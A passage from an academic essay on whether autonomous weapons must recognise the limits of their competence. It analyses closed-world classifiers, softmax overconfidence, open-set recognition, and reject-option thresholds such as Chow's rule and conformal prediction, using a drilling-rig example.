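One objection is that holding fire can be irreversible too. If the vehicle really is a launcher about to fire on a town, the deaths there will be as permanent as the drilling crew's would have been. So the permanence of death favours restraint only if killing is worse than letting die, as Haque holds. Even then, it favours caution in general rather than knowledge of one's limits in particular. Second-order competence would prevent some mistakes, and I think the permanence of death makes those mistakes more serious without separately proving that the competence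 is necessary.

### Devitt's three systems

Devitt shows how a designer might build something like the limits condition into a weapon by imagining three autonomous systems that act on different standards of knowledge. One acts only when it knows, so its designers must make it highly competent in a narrow domain. Her example is the Phalanx, whose safety depends on its simple criteria and where it operates, not on an ability to notice unfamiliar situations.

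Another system acts on rational belief, which may fall short of knowledge. Devitt gives the example of a driverless supply vehicle that predicts how nearby objects will move and plans a route around them. It cannot predict every movement, but the authorities may still certify it for a restricted area if the risk of a harmful collision is low enough. She asks whether a lethal weapon could operate on the same basis, as human soldiers do when they are confused and do their best. She expects people to demand far more competence from the weapon, because the same mistake could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

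Her last system is a drone that combines the two standards. It uses probabilities to navigate and to classify what its camera sees, and carries on when uncertain. Before it targets anyone with lethal intent, it must switch to reflective knowledge, the grade at which Sosa's archer also judges whether the shot is within her competence. The switch involves further checks in the drone's own systems and appropriate human input.

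The proposal sensibly sets a higher standard for killing than for steering. But it applies the lower standard to classification, although the attack depends on the label. If the drone has labelled a rig as a launcher and the later checks rely on that label, they will not save the crew. The reflective stage must be able to recheck what the vehicle is. Devitt suggests that layered probabilistic models might one day provide reflective knowledge. Her present-day example, the Tomahawk cruise missile, corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps, a method that establishes the missile's position but does not identify what it will hit.

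Another of Devitt's examples is closer to what the limits condition requires. A drone normally relies on visual classification, a human operator and separate intelligence to identify a target. If it loses communications and has only its camera and internal processing, she thinks it may have to withdraw. It would then be responding to a limit on its competence. However, a lost radio link is easy to detect, but a new kind of vehicle gives no such obvious sign that the drone has reached a limit.

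Devitt does not argue for or against autonomous weapons, and does not say how competent the drone that combines both standards would have to be before anyone released it into combat.

### Whether reliability is enough

Devitt explains reliabilism with the example of a thermometer. People can check its readings from outside, and accurate readings are valuable even though the thermometer cannot justify them. She adds that agents with beliefs are more complicated. But a critic of the limits condition can ask why a weapon needs to know anything about itself when a trustworthy thermometer does not. People trust their lives to parachutes and car brakes because these perform well in tests. The critic concludes that if a weapon attacks the wrong target less often than any alternative, it does not also need to know its limits.

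This objection is hard to dismiss from the point of view of the people at risk. If the army rejected the weapon least likely to kill drilling crews and chose one that kills more of them but can recognise some of its own limits, the crews could fairly complain that the army was putting a philosophical refinement ahead of their lives.

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, discusses the similar objection that a machine need not represent the law as long as it acts lawfully. Schieman has some sympathy with this but gives two replies. The first is that complying with a rule is different from following it. A man who types with his shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that requires shoes at the keyboard, but the rule does not explain why he wears them. The second is that trained networks do well on cases that lie between known ones but have so far struggled with cases beyond them.

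Neither reply refutes the claim that reliability is enough. The drilling crew do not care why a munition spares them. A network that fails on cases beyond its training is unreliable in those cases, and an advocate of reliability already counts that against it. The advocate can ask for test results that include such cases.

### Two weapons

Suppose an army must choose between two weapons. In each engagement, the weapon has a vehicle in view and either attacks or holds fire, and for simplicity every error is a wrongful attack. Weapon A errs in 1% of familiar cases and in 60% of unfamiliar ones, which it cannot recognise as unfamiliar. Weapon B errs in 3% of familiar cases but recognises every unfamiliar case and holds fire. The number of wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements depends on how many of the cases are unfamiliar:

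| Share of unfamiliar cases | Wrongful attacks by A | Wrongful attacks by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.9 | 29.7 |
| about 3.2% | about 29 | about 29 |
| 5% | 39.5 | 28.5 |

If 5% of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, for example, A makes 9.5 wrongful attacks among the 950 familiar cases and 30 among the 50 unfamiliar ones. B makes 28.5 among the familiar cases and none among the unfamiliar ones. The two weapons make the same number of wrongful attacks when 0.01(1 − *u*) + 0.6*u* = 0.03(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, so *u* is about 3.2%.

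Where unfamiliar cases are rare, then, A makes little more than half as many wrongful attacks as B, even though A cannot recognise its limits. A strict limits condition would still forbid A and permit B, which would mean almost 14 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000 engagements. B also lets some lawful targets go, since a few of the unfamiliar vehicles may be new models of enemy launcher. A weapon that was as accurate as A and held fire in unfamiliar cases, as B does, would be better than either, but the army may not be able to get one.

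The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend some autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They treat the question as one of tolerable error rates, and hold that what matters morally is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. But A's error rate varies by place, from about 1.6% of engagements in one to about 4% in another, while B's never exceeds 3%. A regulator with a limit of 3% could approve B for use anywhere, but A only where unfamiliar cases make up less than about 3.4% of the total.

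A can still be the better choice when the share is unknown. If a commander thinks that 1% and 5% are equally likely, A can be expected to make 27.7 wrongful attacks and B 29.1. B becomes the better choice when there is a large enough chance that the share is much higher than anyone planned for. If there is one chance in ten that it is 30%, and it is otherwise 1%, the expected number of wrongful attacks is about 33 for A and 29 for B, because at 30% A would make 187 and B only 21.

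Such a chance is hard to rule out in war, because the enemy can influence the share of unfamiliar cases. Schmitt and Schauss note that weaker armed groups deliberately blend in with civilians and fight close to them. Tests before a campaign may therefore be a poor guide to what a weapon will meet during it. An advocate of reliability thus has strong reason to value the ability to recognise unfamiliar cases, but only as insurance against not knowing how common they will be.

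### Two soldiers with the same record

Two hypothetical snipers, Ines and Ruth, can help show whether knowing one's limits also matters in its own right. Each has fired on a hundred vehicles, all of kinds she knew well, without making a mistake. No drilling rig ever came down the road, but if one had, Ines would have noticed that it was unfamiliar and held her fire, while Ruth would have shot the driver.

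Lazar's idea of security helps to explain what is troubling about Ruth. He thinks people are insecure to the extent that others leave it to luck whether they are wrongfully harmed. A drilling crew in the next valley was safe from Ines because she would have recognised that their rig was unfamiliar, but safe from Ruth only because they never drove past her. The snipers' records do not show this difference.

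It is less clear that any of Ruth's shots was wrong. Lazar considers a version of Allie who correctly thinks there is a 1% chance someone is inside the building, but would have gone ahead at 80%. He tentatively treats her recklessness as a flaw in her character, not in her action. By the same reasoning, Ruth's hundred shots were as good as Ines's, and the fault lies in Ruth or in the decision to post her there.

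This distinction is much less help to a defender of Weapon A. Ruth did not choose all her dispositions when she pulled the trigger, but a commander who launches a weapon chooses how it will treat every vehicle that might appear. A disposition that would be a character flaw in a sniper is, in a weapon, part of what the commander decides to deploy. The people nearby can object to that decision even if no rig ever arrives.

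Their objection still depends on the possibility of a rig arriving. Suppose both snipers move to a ship so far from civilian traffic that only enemy missiles can come within range. Ruth's blindness to unfamiliar vehicles now endangers nobody. Anyone who still thought she must not fire would be valuing self-knowledge for its own sake, and would need a reason other than protecting people from mistakes.

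Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for objections that would hold even if autonomous weapons brought about the best possible outcomes. They propose that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only to agents who can understand the value of human life, and that machines cannot understand it. This is an argument for requiring moral understanding rather than knowledge of one's limits, because it would rule out a munition that always recognised when a vehicle was unfamiliar as firmly as one that never did.

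So the argument for the limits condition is strongest when the condition is meant to protect against unfamiliar cases that nobody can rule out in advance. On this reading, it allows an exception where there are good grounds to expect no such cases, as with the Phalanx at sea. A munition over an ordinary road would not qualify for the exception, because nobody can list everything that might drive along it.

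## Why a closed-world classifier cannot detect its own ignorance

Step 2 claims that a closed-world classifier cannot recognise its own limits. The fairest test of this claim uses a bare classifier, one without a confidence threshold or a separate novelty test. Bare classifiers are also common in this field. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022) reports that existing target-recognition algorithms assume the same classes in use as in training, and perform poorly on any others.

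### From an image to a confidence

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The munition's classifier is a neural network, which transforms these numbers in a series of layers. The later layers produce features, numbers that measure how strongly the image shows certain patterns. The last layer combines the features into one score per category, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

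Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, few of which have a neat meaning. But suppose this one has only two: one for a wheeled chassis and one for a long steel structure on top. An image of the drilling rig gets a value of 2 for each. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

| Category | Weight for wheels | Weight for long structure | Score for the rig |
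|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rocket launcher | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Supply truck | 2 | −1 | 2 |

A function called softmax then turns the scores into confidences. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the confidence in category *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)],

where exp(*z*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *z*. For the rig, the three exponentials are about 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, and their sum is 413.5. The confidence in "rocket launcher" is therefore 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. "Supply truck" gets about 0.018 and "tank" about 0.007.

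The three confidences have the same denominator, so they always add up to 1. Anything that lowers the confidence in "launcher" must raise the confidence in "tank" or "truck", because the classifier has no "none of these" category. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult) gives the example of a network with 1,000 categories that labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball because that category had the highest score.

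### What softmax discards

Suppose instead that the scores had been −5, 0 and −4, each 6 lower than before. The exponentials are about 0.007, 1 and 0.018, and their sum is 1.025, so the confidence in "launcher" is again 0.976. All three confidences are unchanged because subtracting 6 from every score divides every exponential by exp(6), which cancels out of the fraction. The softmax output depends only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level.

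The overall level of the scores might have been informative. Scores of 1, 6 and 2 could mean that the image fits "launcher" well, while scores of −5, 0 and −4 could mean that it fits no class well and "launcher" is only the closest match. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposes using this "extra degree of freedom" to estimate how typical an input is. Its measure is the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is 6.02 for the higher set and 0.02 for the lower one.

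The discarded level would not necessarily have shown that the rig was unknown. In ordinary training the level has no effect on the confidences, so nothing makes it meaningful. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the average score is often similar for known and unknown images. The pattern tended to differ, with unknown images usually having a lower top score and higher scores for the other categories. Sometimes, though, the scores don't differ at all. A real launcher with a value of 2 for both features would get the same three scores as the rig, so no method that uses only the scores could tell the two vehicles apart.

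### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident, not less, on inputs very unlike its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

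The theorem says what happens when one takes an input *x* and multiplies all its numbers by a growing factor *α*. Provided that no two categories have identical weights in any region, then for almost every *x* there is a category *k* for which

*p*ₖ(*αx*) → 1 as *α* → ∞.

Hein and colleagues consider the proviso very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks it. The proof has three steps:

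1. As *α* grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one that extends for ever.
2. In that region, each score changes at a constant rate as *α* grows. Because the weights differ, one category almost always gains on all the others.
3. The lead of that category grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

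In the two-feature example, doubling both of the rig's features from 2 to 4 doubles the scores to 2, 12 and 4, and raises the confidence in "launcher" from 0.976 to 0.9996. The implied chance that the vehicle is something else falls from about one in 41 to one in 2,600. Yet the more extreme features may make the vehicle less like anything in the training data rather than more like a launcher.

A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing by two would bring the confidence back to 0.976, but the lead would still grow without limit as the input moved further from the data. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the result, under further assumptions, to more elaborate measures of uncertainty and to groups of ReLU networks that pool their answers. These measures also settle at a fixed value as the input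 moves away from the data.

### How far the theorem reaches

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so cannot be multiplied by ever larger factors. They tested something close to it by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, these networks and two others still gave over 98% of the noise images a confidence above 95%.

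The theorem also covers only one type of network. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that people often overstate its scope and that it does not automatically extend to networks with smooth units. But a smooth network they measured diverged in both directions, although the shape of a single unit suggested that it would flatten out in one of them. Many modern networks also include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in extremely wide networks one such step keeps the expected output within bounds, however far the input is from the training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a similar bound for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when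 they normalise their final representation. The proof that confidence must approach 1 does not work when scores are bounded. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence, as the rig's modest scores of 1, 6 and 2 do.

A more serious limitation for the argument about weapons is that the theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, whereas a drilling rig is dangerous because it is close to that data. The digit network had an average confidence of 0.991 on new digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.492 on grey photographs of animals and vehicles. Among real images, then, its confidence fell with unfamiliarity, and the unfamiliar images that looked most like digits received the highest confidence. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces overconfidence to unknown inputs whose features overlap with those of known classes.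 The theorem shows that a designer cannot rely on confidence falling as inputs get further from the training data, but it does not explain why the classifier mistakes a rig for a launcher, which depends on what the network learned in training.

### What training rewards

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy, which for each training image is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct category. If a picture of a real launcher receives 0.976, the penalty is about 0.025, and if it receives 0.9996, the penalty is about 0.0004. Training therefore keeps widening the correct category's lead over the others even after the network labels the image correctly. Valdenegro-Toro describes a remedy called label smoothing, which lowers the target confidence for the correct category. With three categories and the typical setting, that target is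 0.933 instead of 1. This restrains the network's confidence about launchers but sets no target for rigs.

The total penalty is a sum over the training images, and none of them shows a rig. Two networks could give identical outputs for every training image, yet one could give the rig 0.976 for "launcher" while the other gives it a third for each category. Their penalties would be equal, so minimizing the penalty would not favor the more cautious network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about features. Training a network only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a dog from both, even though the distinction is easy.

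However, training can produce an ability that it does not reward. The digit network was less confident about photographs, although nobody had trained it to be. Such by-products are erratic. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes networks trained to recognise five classes of military target in radar images and then tested on other targets too. The highest confidence separated known targets from unknown ones clearly in one test, but much less distinctly in another. Good results with one set of unfamiliar vehicles are therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform on the next set.

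### Three readings of "structurally cannot"

Ramos wrote that AI "structurally cannot" replace a human being in close combat. The phrase could mean three things when applied to the munition's classifier and its ignorance of rigs: that the classifier has no output for unknown objects, that it has no features that would reveal them, or that its training did not reward detecting them.

The classifier is built with no output for the unknown. A bare classifier would return "launcher" even at a confidence of 0.4, as long as the other two categories scored lower.

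This is also the easiest defect to repair, because designers can add a fourth category. Some programs that find objects in images already have a "background" category, but *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) points out that this covers things people labelled as background in training, not things nobody foresaw. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), such a program may give an unknown object a known label or ignore it. If it ignored the rig, the crew would again survive only by luck.

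Bendale and Boult replaced softmax with OpenMax, which compares an image's scores with the average scores for correctly classified images of the same category. If they are far apart, it moves some confidence to an "unknown" output. In their tests, OpenMax rejected many images that softmax had accepted. *COSTARR* (2025) credits it as the foundational work of its kind, but reports that in experiments it did little better than a good ordinary classifier. An "unknown" output helps little unless something in the network activates it when an image is unfamiliar.

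Whether a closed-world classifier's features can reveal an unfamiliar object depends on the particular network and object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats. A test based on distances between features scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so this network's features largely lacked the information needed to identify these dogs as unfamiliar.

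Larger networks trained on more varied data do better, because they need more features for their own task. A classifier that also had to recognise cranes and fire engines might well learn a feature that distinguishes a folded mast from launch rails. To estimate the most that the features could reveal, Li and colleagues trained a separate program to tell known images from unknown ones by their features. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this program scored more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of images. They call that error irreducible, but their program could draw only straight boundaries between the two groups, and a more flexible one might have done better. Their program also learned from examples of the unknown classes, which the designers of a weapon would not have.

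Ordinary training does not penalize high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but designers can add such a penalty. Hein and colleagues penalized high confidence on images of random noise, including the worst cases they could find near each one. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on images of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes of everyday objects, the average was 0.764 both before and after. The penalty therefore greatly reduced average confidence on images that looked nothing like the training data, but had no effect on the average for images that resembled it, as a rig resembles a launcher.

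Using real objects instead of noise is difficult for a different reason, which is that the set of unknown classes is unbounded, as Valdenegro-Toro notes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The munition's designers could include drilling rigs among their examples, but rigs would then no longer be novel, and the same problem would arise with any other vehicle they had not thought of.

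So step 2 is true of a bare classifier, mainly because it has no output for registering that an input is unfamiliar. This does not mean that every machine has this defect. A radial basis function network, another kind of classifier, scores an input by how close it is to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that when the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, and with three categories each confidence approaches one third. This network also has a closed list of categories and uses softmax, so neither feature makes high confidence far from the data inevitable. It could still mistake a rig for a launcher if the two were close by its measure of distance.

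Rocha and colleagues make the broader claim that a model can reliably identify what its training data leave undetermined only if it uses an exact rule instead of a fitted approximation. In their example, involving a mathematical wave pattern, a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify the 56.3% of distant questions that the data were enough to answer. Groups of neural networks gave wrong answers to those same questions with high confidence. Even if the claim is right, it counts against fitted approximations, not machines in general. It also offers little practical help with the munition, because nobody has an exact rule for what a rocket launcher looks like from the air.

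Even if step 2 is true, it also doesn't determine what a whole weapon can do, since other parts of the weapon might supply what the classifier lacks.

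## Whether holding fire at low confidence meets the condition

The simplest addition is a confidence threshold. The classifier still returns one of its three labels, but the munition attacks only if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, by holding fire or referring the case to a person. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that this answers step 2, because the weapon as a whole now stops when confidence is low. How high the threshold should be depends on how much worse it is to attack wrongly than to let a target go.

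### Setting the threshold

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out a theory of when a character-reading machine should reject a doubtful letter instead of guessing, and he developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that can reject doubtful letters makes fewer mistakes but leaves more letters unread. Under Chow's rule, it rejects a letter whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from rejecting.

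For the munition, let a missed target cost 1 and a wrongful attack cost *w*, and let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target. Attacking has an expected cost of *w*(1 − *p*). Holding fire has an expected cost of *p*, because it loses something only if the vehicle was a target. Attacking is the better choice when

*w*(1 − *p*) < *p*, which is the same as *p* > *w*/(*w* + 1).

If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 20/21, or 0.952. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.980. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any choice between two classes from how bad each possible error is. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's own version, in which declining is equally bad whatever the case turns out to be. That would make the thresholds 0.95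 and 0.98, which hardly differ from those above. The rule also matches the formula that Schmitt and Schauss proposed for lawful attacks, with *w* equal to *H*/*V*.

The munition cannot measure *p* directly, so its designers use the classifier's confidence instead. Taken literally, the closed-world assumption would make this unnecessary, because all three categories are military and every vehicle on the road would therefore be a lawful target. Suppose the designers are more careful and treat 1 minus the confidence as the chance of a wrongful attack.

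Using confidence in this way departs from Chow, who assumed complete knowledge of how common each class is and how probable it is given the input. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that this knowledge is usually unavailable in real problems. In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) conclude that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidences are only estimates from data. Small errors do no harm as long as they leave the confidence on the right side of the threshold, but the errors may not be small in the cases that matter.

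### Trading coverage against error

Engineers can also set the threshold by experiment. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) evaluate a classifier that may abstain using its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. Given a trained network and a target error rate, their method uses a sample of labelled images to search for a threshold that keeps errors below the target without giving up more coverage than necessary.

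A test on CIFAR-10 used about 5,000 images to set the confidence threshold and another 5,000 to check it. The network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to classify all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The method guaranteed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true error rate would exceed the bound it reported.

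The limits condition seems to require something much like the ability "to know what you don't know", which Geifman and El-Yaniv call a rudimentary kind of self-awareness. Their guarantee, however, assumes that the images used to set the threshold and the images the network is given later are independent draws from the same source. Every image in their test belonged to one of the ten classes. If a munition passed the same kind of test on tanks, launchers and supply trucks, the guarantee would not cover any other kind of object.

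### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of one. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, explain how to turn it into a rule for abstaining. The method needs a measure of how unusual an image is for a given label, such as one minus the confidence in that label.

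Suppose the designers have kept back 99 pictures with known labels, and a new image arrives with a confidence of 0.976 in "launcher". They try each label in turn:

- Under "launcher", the image has a strangeness of 0.024. Say 60 of the 99 pictures are at least as strange under their true labels. Counting the new image itself, that makes 61 out of 100.
- Under "supply truck", its strangeness is 0.982, and only one of the pictures is as strange, which makes 2 out of 100.
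- Under "tank", its strangeness is 0.993 and none of the pictures is as strange, which makes 1 out of 100.

The designers accept errors in 5% of cases, so they set the munition to keep every label that scores above 0.05. Only "launcher" remains, so the munition attacks. It would have held fire if two labels had remained.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time, however faulty the classifier is. This guarantee requires the new image and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning any order of the images was equally probable. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source, but it still rules out a new image of a different sort from the old ones.

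Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). The sets could omit the correct label for every vehicle of some rare kind and still include it 95% of the time overall. For a munition that fires only on single-label sets, the error rate that matters is the rate among those sets, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that several earlier papers miscalculated. Suppose a classifier with two categories returns both labels for half of all images and never returns an empty set. A set with both labels is always right, so the errors, which make up 5% of all images, fall entirely in the other half, and 10% of the single-label sets are wrong.

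### The drilling rig passes

The rig's image gets a confidence of 0.976 in "launcher", because softmax compares the three scores only with one another. At *w* = 20 the threshold is 0.952, so the munition attacks. Conformal prediction leads to the same result, because it gives the rig the single-label set in the example above.

At *w* = 50 the threshold is 0.980, so the munition holds fire and the crew survives. But it would also hold fire on a real launcher with the same scores, so it attacks less often without being any better at telling a rig from a launcher. And if a different view doubled both of the rig's features, the confidence would be 0.9996, and the munition would attack unless *w* was above about 2,600.

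Recalibrating confidence does not help much either. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that answers its easiest cases first. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, ideal ordering would let it answer 90% of cases without error. Performance therefore depends on the order in which cases pass the threshold, and methods that only rescale confidence leave that order unchanged or nearly so. In the paper's experiments, the standard rescaling made confidence match accuracy much better but left the gap from the ideal largely unchanged. Pooling the answers of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the order.

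Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between a classifier declining ambiguous inputs (ambiguity rejection) and declining novel ones (novelty rejection). A confidence threshold can work well for ambiguous inputs. If half the training images of a particular tarpaulin-covered shape show launchers and half show supply trucks, training pushes the confidence towards 0.5, and the munition holds fire. Training does not push the confidence down in this way for a novel input such as a rig.

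Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count an empty set as a novelty rejection, since it means no label fits well enough. But with a strangeness measure based on confidence, a set can be empty only if even the top label has unusually low confidence, and the rig's top label has a confidence of 0.976. A different strangeness measure might do better, but detecting the rig would then depend on that measure.

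### Two missing numbers

The threshold leaves out the possibility that an object is of an unknown kind. Suppose that 5% of the objects the munition meets are of unknown kinds, and that these produce an image like this one five times as often as known kinds do. Out of 10,000 objects, 9,500 are known and 500 are unknown. If 1% of the known objects and 5% of the unknown ones produce such an image, there are 95 images of known objects and 25 of unknown ones. About 93 of these 120 images show a launcher, so the probability of a launcher is about 0.77, and the munition should hold fire.

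This counts every unknown vehicle as civilian. If half of them were new models of enemy launcher, the probability of a lawful target would still be only about 0.88. If unknown kinds produce the image five times as often, the munition should hold fire when more than about one object in 200 is unknown.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove the general result. The best rule for abstaining adds two quantities and compares the sum with the cost of rejecting a known case. One is the expected cost of error if the input is of a known kind. The other is

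(extra cost of answering an unknown case) × *u*/(1 − *u*) × *g*,

where *u* is the share of unknown inputs and *g* is how many times as often unknown kinds produce this input as known ones do. For the rig at *w* = 20, the first quantity is 20 × 0.024, or 0.48. The second is 20 × 0.05/0.95 × 5, or about 5.3. The sum is far above 1, the cost of letting a target go. If *u* is zero, the second quantity disappears, leaving 0.48, and the munition attacks. That is Chow's original rule, which is therefore correct only in a closed world. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches a similar rule by another route.

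The designers might try to measure *u*. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the coverage of ordinary conformal sets can drop by as much as the chance of meeting a new kind, so at *u* = 5% a guarantee of 95% could fall to 90%. Their remedy is to add a "joker" to the set, which stands for all the labels nobody has seen. To decide when to add it, they build on an estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next object is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of objects seen. If observers logged 1,000 vehicles on a road and saw 50 kinds only once, the estimate would be 5%.

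The munition's training pictures cannot supply this estimate. The designers chose three kinds of vehicle and collected many pictures of each, so no kind appears exactly once and the estimate would be zero whatever drives along the road. A proper survey of the road would help, but only while the traffic stayed the same.

The number *g* is harder to find, because nobody has pictures of kinds that nobody has thought of. It also has to vary from image to image, and be high for rigs and low for launchers. If the designers assumed that *g* was 5 for every image, the probability of a launcher could never exceed 0.79, even at a confidence of 1, and at *w* = 20 the munition would never attack anything.

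Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2025), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, describe a system that matches faces, voices and whales, among other things, against a gallery of known individuals. They set the share of unknowns by hand at one half, and report that earlier work found the results robust to this choice. They also assume that unknowns are spread evenly over the space of possible features. That may be reasonable for strangers' faces, but a rig's features lie close to a launcher's. An even spread puts very few unknowns near the launcher's features, so *g* would be small and the munition might well attack.

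### Abstaining when conditions change

Conditions can also change without any new kind of vehicle appearing. Suppose the designers trained the classifier on equal numbers of each kind, but on the road 90% of the military vehicles are supply trucks, 9% are tanks and only 1% are launchers. Elkan shows how to correct a two-class classifier's probabilities for such a change, provided that each class still produces the same images. Applying the same reasoning to three categories reduces the rig's 0.976 to 0.37. Designers can make this correction only if they know the new mix. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal prediction's guarantee also failed when either the images or the frequencies of the diagnoses changed.

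Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer slides from a different hospital. Although the categories were the same as in training, the classifiers fell further short of ideal performance as the photographs got worse and when the hospital changed. Abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases, and the classifiers became what Rabanser and Papernot call "over-confidently wrong". A confidence threshold is therefore not entirely reliable even for familiar vehicles, which a munition may have to identify through dust or smoke.

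A related problem is that a system's confidence may not reflect how much evidence it has. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos. When Gemini received only a third as many frames, its confidence changed only modestly. A sensible observer who saw a vehicle for one second instead of three would usually be less sure what it was.

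Several recent methods try to restore the guarantees. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions to estimate how much coverage has been lost and to recover some of it. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduce the loss when there is a limit on how far the appearance of each class has changed, though the sets become larger. A munition that attacks only on single-label sets would then hold fire more often. That is acceptable for the sake of safety, but a limit on how much launchers have changed in appearance implies nothing about rigs.

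Learning theory offers a more optimistic result. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on machines that learn by imitation, notes that no method that must act in every case can give a guarantee without assumptions about how conditions will change. It credits PQ learning, a framework from 2020, with showing that a guarantee becomes possible when the method can abstain. But a learner in that framework also receives unlabelled examples of the new conditions and can abstain where they differ from the old ones, rather than relying on a fixed confidence threshold for a classifier trained earlier.

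### When holding fire does harm

So far a missed target has had a fixed cost of 1, but in war that cost varies greatly. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most research treats the cost of rejection as constant, although in reality it may vary.

A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under three seconds, so a ship's gun that holds fire has no time to reassess the target. If failing to shoot down a missile would be four times as bad as shooting at the wrong object, *w* is one quarter and the threshold is 0.2. Chow's rule then requires the gun to fire at some objects that are probably not missiles. If such an object has nobody aboard, firing does not conflict with the limits condition, which applies only to decisions to kill. If it might be an airliner, the rule and the condition can conflict, because Chow's rule permits firing at an unidentified object whenever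 enough is at stake and the limits condition does not.

Troops under rocket fire are in a similar position. Suppose the munition is circling above them, the launcher is about to fire again, and a vehicle below is 77% likely to be that launcher. If another salvo would kill about as many soldiers as there are people in a drilling crew, *w* is 1 and the rule favours attacking. Haque would object to treating killing and letting die as equal, though he also accepts less certainty when an attack would save more people. A single threshold would not be right for both this situation and a search along a quiet road.

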